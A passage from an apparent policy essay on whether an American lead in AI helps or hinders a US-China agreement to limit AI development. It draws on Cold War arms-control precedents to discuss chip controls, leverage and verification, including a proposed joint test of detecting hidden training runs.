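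So an American lead that made Beijing more willing to sign could make Washington less interested, and Trump has already treated that lead as a reason to keep going. The calculation also assumes that a halt is worth as much to China when it is far behind as when it is close, which Chinese leaders would probably dispute. If American laboratories stopped with a two-year lead, they could break the agreement and win before China could catch up, so Beijing would want much stricter inspections than if the two countries were level.

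The Cold War offers some support for both sides. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control under the Baruch Plan. The United States would have given up its bombs only after inspections were working, and the Soviet Union refused to remain behind until then. The INF Treaty, by contrast, followed American pressure. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983 when American missiles began arriving in Europe, but they returned in 1985, and the two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

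The pressure worked in 1987 because the United States was willing to give up the missiles that had created it. Chip controls could work the same way if Washington offered to relax some of them in return for inspections. That would be risky, because China would keep the chips even if the agreement collapsed. But if Washington won't give up any of its advantage, Beijing has little reason to think it would gain anything by accepting limits.

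Waiting for a larger lead also makes an agreement harder to check. In the example above, two years of better algorithms would cut the power a dangerous hidden site needs from 89 megawatts to 10. Some verification tools will take at least two years to develop, so the two countries would have to start on them well before they were ready to accept a limit.

The United States and China could draw on a Cold War precedent for agreeing to limits and checking each other's compliance. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately and did not ratify the treaty. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar experiment with a few hundred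 old chips in a third country. One team would try to hide a forbidden training run among ordinary work, and the other would try to find it.
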